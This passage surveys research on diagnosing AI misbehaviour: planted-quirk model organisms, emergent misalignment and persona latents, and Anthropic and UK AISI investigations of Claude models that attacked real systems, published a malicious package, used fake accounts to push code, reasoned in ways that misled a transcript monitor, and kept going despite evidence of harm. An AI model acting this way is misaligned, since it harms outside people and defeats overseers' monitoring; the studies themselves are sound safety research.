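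Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely with 61 small models of about one billion parameters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to instil three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find by any means. The success of activation oracles, steering and two methods that translate activations into words still varied greatly with the training method.

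Two of the training methods often produced quirks that were harder to detect. One mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training instead of adding it at the end, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. The other trained a model without the quirk on the answers of a model that had it. Results on models with a fault added at the end may therefore overstate how well the tools work.

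Planting a fault can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these small models and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool may thus do badly on a test model because the training damaged it. To reduce the damage, they average the weights before and after the fault was planted:

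$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{faulty}}$$

A smaller $q$ makes the model more normal but weakens the fault, so the researcher picks a value that balances the two. This makes the test fairer, but the fault still comes from training aimed at producing it.

### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools for examining a model's internals on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected answers by open models, mostly to real user prompts, and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, in one short program, a function called with 10 and 2 returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

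They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them.

Their explanation is that a planted secret stands out. If the concept "gold" is active in a conversation that never mentions gold, an auditor can guess that it matters. In the programming example, the cause was already in the prompt, so it didn't stand out from everything else the model was representing.

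This is a serious warning about results from planted faults, but the test was about which part of a prompt triggered an answer, whereas the auditing game was about what training had taught the model. The test also excluded ablation and patching, since using them would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. And internal tools are unnecessary when a simple edit to the prompt reveals the cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues accept this, but regard failure on such cases as a bad sign for harder ones.

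### When the training data are at hand

In the earlier experiments on the hidden objective, internal tools succeeded by helping the auditor trace the model's behaviour back to the training documents. An auditor who already has those documents and has noticed a suspicious habit may not need the tools. They help more when the auditor doesn't know what to search for or hasn't realised that several habits are related.

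The game is much harder without the data. Anthropic found that automated auditors identified the objective less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, and 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders. Although these rates are low, an auditor can sometimes recover the objective from activations without first finding the documents.

Real training data would rarely be as helpful as the game's documents, which described both the errors and the motive for exploiting them. The examples behind a real fault may be very rare, or no particular examples may be responsible. The malformed examples behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies contained no explanation of the fault, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues report that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A developer could have checked that guess by searching the training data for English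 prompts with foreign-language answers, without examining the model's activations.

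## Why narrow bad training made models misbehave broadly

Training a language model on one narrow fault can also produce unrelated faults. Betley and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that such models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. They classified 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

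The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain the effect.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

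### Comparing a model before and after training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first tested whether the effect also occurred outside code. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any one subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on right answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

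Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that the training relied on something the model already represented. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained models.

To find this representation, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of the base model behind GPT-4o. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after the bad training, and ranked the latents by how much their average strength had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. Ten latents produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

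The strongest of the ten latents responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it responded to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by having the model play a character. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Adding the strongest latent to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice.

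Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas, including malicious ones, from the text it is first trained on. When the model is later trained on examples of bad car advice, strengthening a malicious persona reduces the training error because that persona makes such advice more likely. But the persona also affects answers on other subjects, so the model becomes broadly misaligned.

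The latent could also serve as an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad and tests still showed no misalignment. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case, since they already knew about the misbehaviour, could elicit it reliably and were comparing two models that differed by a short, narrow course of training.

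### Retraining on good answers

OpenAI repaired the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code, without using the latent. Its misalignment fell to about zero. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment after 35 training steps. However, the model repaired with health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code, so retraining on another subject may suppress the broad misalignment without undoing what the model learned from the insecure code.

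Such quick recoveries can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to realign it, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths. This result comes from a different model and dataset, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's, but researchers should test repairs with good and bad answers of similar length and style.

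Later in 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents that had weakened during the bad training. Many were active on explanations, advice and answers in question-and-answer text. The latent that weakened most was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent.

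Subtracting these latents from the original model usually did much less to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore distinguishes latents that drive misalignment from latents that protect against it. The distinction matters for diagnosis because strengthening a protective latent can restore good behaviour even if something else caused the bad behaviour.

### Comparing two answers from the same model

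To compare latents before and after training, developers need a closely related model without the fault, which they may not have. The latents that changed most may also have little to do with the fault. For example, training on bad health advice could greatly strengthen a latent for medical vocabulary, even if that latent doesn't promote harmful answers over harmless ones.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) avoid both problems by comparing answers from a single model. A misaligned model still answers well some of the time, so they sample several completions of the same prompt and pair a bad one, $C$, with a good one, $C'$.

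For each completion, the loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to it. Let $a_t$ be the activation in a middle layer at token $t$ of the prompt, $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. The latent's attribution at that token is

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

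This is the estimate from the introduction of how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along the latent's direction were set to its average. A positive value means that the latent made the completion more likely. The researchers average the attribution over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the result for the good completion, and average over all the pairs:

$$\Delta_i = \underset{\text{pairs}}{\text{mean}}\Big[\underset{t}{\text{mean}}\;\delta_{i,t}(C) - \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\;\delta_{i,t}(C')\Big]$$

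Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations in the formula are the same and only the gradients differ. A latent scores highly only if it is unusually active on the prompt and makes the bad completion more likely relative to the good one.

Suppose a prompt has one token and two latents of interest, one for medicine and one for outrage. The medical latent is 5 above its average, with gradients of −0.10 for the bad answer and −0.09 for the good one. Its attributions are 0.50 and 0.45, a difference of 0.05. The outrage latent is only 1 above its average, but its gradients are −0.30 and +0.20, so its attributions are 0.30 and −0.20, a difference of 0.50. The outrage latent therefore ranks far above the medical latent as an explanation of the bad answer, even though the medical latent is further above its average and has the larger attribution for the bad answer alone.

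Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions the model itself produced, because the aim is to find what caused its answers. The score is only an estimate, so they follow it with steering.

### One latent at the top of both lists

The researchers tested the method on two faulty models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected 35 pairs of completions for the first fault and 148 for the second, and steered with the top 100 latents in each case. They subtracted each latent in the faulty model to see whether the fault became rarer, and added it in a well-behaved model to see whether the fault appeared.

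For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the faulty and the well-behaved model. In both tests, the attribution list contained more latents that could increase or reduce the fault, and their average effect was larger. This is good evidence that the attribution score is better than the difference in activation at finding latents that affect the behaviour.

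The same latent had the largest effect in both tests, with steering increasing misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%. It responded to heated political writing and was associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", so the researchers called it "provocative". Answers steered with it were aggressive and extreme.

The researchers did not expect hostility and undue agreement to share a latent. Perhaps both involve an over-the-top tone, but the experiments don't test this. Steering shows what effects the latent can have at a chosen strength, but the evidence that it contributed to the model's ordinary answers comes from the attribution estimate and the effect of subtracting it.

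### Persona vectors and suspicious training data

Chen and colleagues (2025) find directions for character traits without an autoencoder. They give a model standing instructions to be evil or to be kind and take the difference between the resulting activations, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Chen and colleagues call this difference a persona vector.

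*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes two uses for such vectors during fine-tuning. A developer can score the training examples by how far they extend along the vector and inspect the highest-scoring ones before training. The developer can also add the vector to the activations during training, which can prevent the model from acquiring the trait.

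Persona vectors exist long before any bad fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and found that they could still steer the finished model. This fits the idea that bad training strengthens an existing persona, although the training doesn't necessarily use a vector just because it already exists.

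Screening by activation also has a weakness, because training on text that strongly activates a harmful persona may not make a model adopt it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 latents linked to misalignment. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of mockery. Fine-tuning on a latent's top documents made that latent more active in 21 of 23 cases.

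For three of the latents, the researchers cleaned up the best documents and paired them with suitable prompts. Models trained on these human-written texts gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When the training data was instead new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. In the same model, training on pairs inspired by random documents led to misalignment rates of up to 4.0%.

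The subject matter contributed to the misbehavior, but so did either the form of the answers or the way a language model phrases them. A screen based only on a document's activations could flag a villain's monologue that would have done little harm in training.

### The same search in open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search for misaligned persona latents in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17–35%. As before, the latents that became stronger included some for manipulation, sarcasm and prompts meant to make a model drop its safeguards, while latents for refusals and the assistant's identity became weaker.

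About 20% of the candidate latents the researchers selected by meaning could make a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, raised misalignment to 62%, compared with 35% after the bad training itself. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with latents chosen at random from those that had changed most. The highest misalignment rate for each random latent averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2–5% for the selected ones.

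The size of a latent's change after training did not predict how well it could steer the model, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's case for attribution. How well a latent could cause misalignment also did not predict how well subtracting it would remove misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that best induced misalignment did not realign the models across all the subjects, so their misaligned behaviour apparently did not depend entirely on that latent.

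### What could cause it and what did

Steering a finished model cannot show why training produced a behaviour. Interfering with the suspected representation during training is a more direct test. The table shows the share of misaligned answers in four such experiments. They used different questions and judges, so each row is comparable only with its own control.

| Training | Intervention during training | No intervention | With intervention | Random control |
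|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, 14B model (Nadaf) | Persona directions removed | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Bad medical advice, 32B model (Drake and Eberstadt) | Persona direction subtracted | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Bad medical advice, 7B model (Drake and Eberstadt) | Persona direction subtracted | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Insecure code, 32B model (Drake and Eberstadt) | Persona direction added | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.58% |

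Nadaf found a small set of persona directions before any bad training by giving a Qwen model identical answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then comparing the model's activations. Removing these directions throughout the bad training completely prevented broad misalignment, while removing them only after training reduced it by about a third.

This could mean that the training works through these directions. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice, so it may instead have been unable to learn to give it. Nadaf adds that the narrow and broad measures both rely on the same alignment ratings, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

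Drake and Eberstadt's results are stranger, since subtracting the persona direction during training increased misalignment. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction. Suppose the training examples are easiest to fit when activations extend 3 units along the direction. If researchers subtract 2 units during training, the weights must supply 5, and all 5 remain when the subtraction stops. If they add 2 units instead, the weights must supply only 1, which would explain how Chen and colleagues prevented a trait by steering towards it. Nadaf's method sets the component along the persona direction to zero every time the model runs, so the weights cannot compensate this way.

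Adding the direction while training on insecure code made no difference. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that moving a model along the direction isn't enough to make it misaligned. But the example implies that adding the direction should leave less for the weights to learn, so this result is weak evidence against the persona account. The increases after subtraction are more informative because they occurred in all three training runs at each model size and random directions did not produce them. The persona direction was therefore involved in what the model learned from the medical advice.

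Whether training uses the direction also depends on the training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights instead of all the weights. Training the 32B model on insecure code made 3.4% of its answers misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Training it on bad medical advice made 25% misaligned with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning. The original model was the same each time, so a persona's presence in it cannot by itself explain why some training produces misalignment and other training does not.

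Drake and Eberstadt propose that adopting the persona is a shortcut to lower training loss. At the start of training, moving the model towards the persona reduced the loss on insecure code more than on secure code, while moving it in a random direction had almost no effect. LoRA has limited capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so a model trained with it may adopt the persona instead, whereas full fine-tuning can teach a model to write insecure code without the persona. They think bad medical advice is already so close to broad misalignment that even full fine-tuning on it makes the model broadly misaligned. This is their interpretation, and their direct measurements of that closeness only weakly distinguished bad medical advice from insecure code.

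Another approach is to undo part of what the training changed. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3B Qwen model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In each copy, they found the five attention heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction. Three of these heads were the same in all three copies. They then replaced the output of the five heads with what the original model would have computed.

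| Training data | Misaligned | Five selected heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. This is closer to an explanation than adding a vector of arbitrary strength, because it tests a change that the bad training made. But the rates come from only nine prompts, and the remaining misalignment must involve other parts of the model.

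### Explanations that do not rely on an evil persona

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before the bad training, they measured how close a model's activations for each test prompt were to its average activation for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

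The correlation looks somewhat stronger than it should because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best, although the pattern appeared in many layers. They also rewrote the training data in different formats and found that code produced on average about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice or conversation. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the harmful answers showed no consistent relationship with distance.

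They also found that a misalignment direction may not carry over from one kind of bad training to another. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consist of advice, so the shared heads they found may reflect this common format.

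These results are evidence against the idea that a single evil persona takes over regardless of the question. They fit better with Wang and colleagues' account, in which several personas contribute, because a prompt that resembles the training data might activate those personas more strongly. But anyone who relies on the persona account would need to explain why format matters so much.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) attribute the effect to training for too long. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, models had acquired 93% of the coding skill on average.

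Stopping training early is therefore a simple fix that doesn't require looking inside the model, though a developer has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop. It works less reliably with medical data, where it avoided a related decline in truthfulness in 67% of cases. The timing doesn't rule out a persona as the cause, since training could strengthen one gradually before it affects the answers.

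Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and an explanation should account for those differences. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. Wang and colleagues had seen signs of this in GPT-4o. Steering with the villain latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents produced factual errors. To trace a particular harmful answer, a developer may therefore need to compare good and bad completions for that kind of answer, instead of looking for a single general cause of misalignment.

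## Investigating real incidents involving Claude models

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic reported, based on the models' written reasoning, that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

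The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that check new packages. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Whether or not it believed this, the reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it.

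### Tools for checking what a model wrote

Anthropic paused the transcripts at many points and asked the models about their situation. But if a model's reasoning is unreliable, its answers may be too, so the researchers also used methods that don't depend on the model's own account.

One was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that pointed to the cause of the Russian replies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes its two halves, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ where it would normally receive a word, and describes it in four or five short fragments. The reconstructor receives only this description. It runs the description through the model's layers, up to the one that produced $h$, then applies a fitted adjustment to get a rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$. Training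 reduces the error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it more when the reconstruction error is smaller. This objective doesn't require readable English, so researchers first train the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the text that precedes each activation, and later penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

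The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{E\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Suppose two activations, (3, 1) and (1, 3), have an average of (2, 2). Each is at a squared distance of 2 from the average. If the reconstructor returns (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), each squared error is 0.5, and the FVE is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models have FVEs of about 0.6 to 0.8. Each NLA takes activations from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

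The template lens is simpler. Researchers average the activations that come just before a given word, such as "perhaps", across a large body of text. They measure how similar a new activation is to this average. A high similarity suggests the model is in a state that often precedes "perhaps", even if it writes something else.

Anthropic researchers also cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed the evidence the model had just seen, let the model continue many times and counted how often it took the harmful action. This method is like activation patching, but it changes the text instead of the activations. Its main weakness is that everything before the cut stays in place, so the model may be continuing what it had already started.

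Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Trusting them most is questionable here, since the inquiry was about whether the models' statements were reliable.

### What Mythos 5 could recognise

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed other copies of it the tool outputs from the run. The copies saw each output without the rest of the transcript, and judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only 1% of such evidence as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest was real.

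The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. Mythos 5 also had good reason to expect a simulation, since its instructions had described one, but this expectation should have weakened as evidence against it built up.

Mythos 5 became less willing to admit that its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By action 250, the figure was about 15%, and by the time it published the package, around action 1,400, it was close to zero. The figure rose to about 40% after the system replaced the transcript with a summary to save space. New evidence about the internet can't explain that rise, so the answers must have depended partly on how the context presented the situation.

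Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. When it had admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission and claimed complete certainty 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

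Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. Mythos 5 may instead have had no settled belief and formed a new view in response to each question.

### Changing the evidence

The reruns tested whether Mythos 5's view of its surroundings affected its actions. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 had decided to publish the package. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

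Only an unambiguous statement made a difference. When the tool output included a line stating that the host was on the public internet and not a simulation, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

These results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 acted as it did only because it thought the environment was simulated. Making it doubt this hardly changed its behaviour, though making it certain that the environment was real did. One explanation is that it treated any remaining chance of a simulation as permission to continue.

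Another experiment suggests that Mythos 5 also continued partly because it had already started. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

### Signs of doubt in the activations

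Both internal tools found hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. In sentences that described the environment as simulated without expressing any doubt, the template lens showed slightly elevated signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

The NLA gave a similar result. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions contained a signal that it was real. Anthropic counted a case only if the surrounding text didn't mention or question whether things were real, since the descriptions could otherwise have reflected that text.

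The researchers also applied the NLA to answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), they found consistent signs of rationalising, such as the description "building a justification for continuing". Signs counted as consistent if they appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five attempts.

These descriptions can be read benignly. In such an answer, Mythos 5 is arguing that its environment is simulated, and it would probably carry on with the task afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text, not a motive behind it. The word "real" is also ambiguous. At one point, the NLA described a payment page as real when the model had called it simulated in its reasoning, but this could just mean that the page had loaded properly.

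An internal research model that broke into an outside system in another incident provides a comparison. When asked what it would do if it knew its target was real, it often said it would stop but then carried on. The NLA found signs of rationalising in 10 of 210 such answers and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This suggests that the signal doesn't appear at random, but it doesn't rule out the benign reading, because answers in which the model stops contain no argument for continuing.

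Anthropic called its evidence from the model's internals weak and inconclusive on its own. NLAs can make things up, scores for single words are hard to interpret, and the results are only correlations. Anthropic gave them some weight because they agreed with what it had found by questioning the model. Even if Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts, the reruns suggest that doubt alone would not have stopped it.

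### Similar behaviour with different causes

The internal research model responded to evidence differently from Mythos 5. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica and attacked systems it took for other competitors' targets. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real.

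Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 acted against the company's website when Anthropic reran the transcript.

| Added to the transcript | Acted against the website |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
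| Banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's fault was that it failed to check whether it had permission. Anthropic established this by editing transcripts and questioning the model, without examining its activations. A developer who looked only at the outcomes might have missed this fault and concluded that all three models needed to get better at recognising the real internet.

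### Causes in the run and causes in training

A cause in the activations explains how a trained model arrived at an action, while a cause in training explains why the model came to work that way. Researchers can test a cause in the activations by changing an activation and seeing whether the action changes, but to test a cause in training they have to train another copy of the model differently. For the Russian replies, the signal for Russian was a possible cause in the activations, and the malformed training examples were a possible cause in training.

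Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A language model flagged mild forms of this in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. Most commonly, in 42% of the flagged episodes, Mythos 5 justified breaking a rule by arguing that the tests wouldn't check for it. In about 0.025% of episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the environment was simulated. The training environments were in fact simulated, and many of these tasks were faulty, so the intended solution didn't work.

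Both habits became rarer during training, which suggests that the training didn't consistently reward them. The training could still be a cause, because a habit learned from a few episodes could spread to very different situations, as the bad car advice in the previous section did. Anthropic found no single root cause. One of its suggestions is that models trained largely in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

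The researchers built training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. These tasks seemed to reduce the behaviour. They trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks and one without. They worried that the tasks made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released that version. The company now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

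To test this, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider range of these tasks. The researchers scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The midway copy averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the copy with the extra tasks averaged 2.8. Both later versions started from the same weights, so this is good evidence that the extra training helps. It doesn't identify what caused the problem, just as retraining GPT-4o on good health advice didn't explain its earlier misalignment.

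Biased reasoning also can't fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other Claude models. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 on that scale, yet in a simulated version of the incident they took severely harmful actions in 21–39% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Greater ability or persistence might explain the difference.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training tasks are scored, is the main reason some models try to leave their test environment more than others. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to reward hack carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while none of the released models did. This shows that such training can produce similar behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

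### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A second investigation examined tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This time, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to push for its approval. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

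*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AISI researchers edited the summary that replaced the transcript partway through the run. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the attack.

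After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even after all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Depending on the model, 11–57% of attacking runs included written reasoning about possible harm to real people or systems.

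The researchers also listed 15 kinds of argument that clearly didn't support the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also use. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of these arguments supported continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning. Their evidence comes from its behaviour, written reasoning and answers, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify a model's own account.

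According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer ones behave much better. The table compares AISI's test on 100 simulated scenarios with Anthropic's September test. Anthropic's test counted more kinds of harmful action and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

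| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, but AISI can't rule out that these models held back because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of AISI's scenarios, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

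METR, an independent organisation that investigates such incidents, has agreed to examine Anthropic's four cases, with access to staff and to transcripts beyond those of the incidents. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. None of the findings above come from METR's reviews.

### Whether the descriptions explain or only identify

Anthropic's interpretability team has made root-cause investigations a priority (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). NLAs are supposed to help answer questions such as whether a model recognises a test without saying so. But several tests from October and November 2026 suggest that NLAs describe an activation's general subject more accurately than its details.

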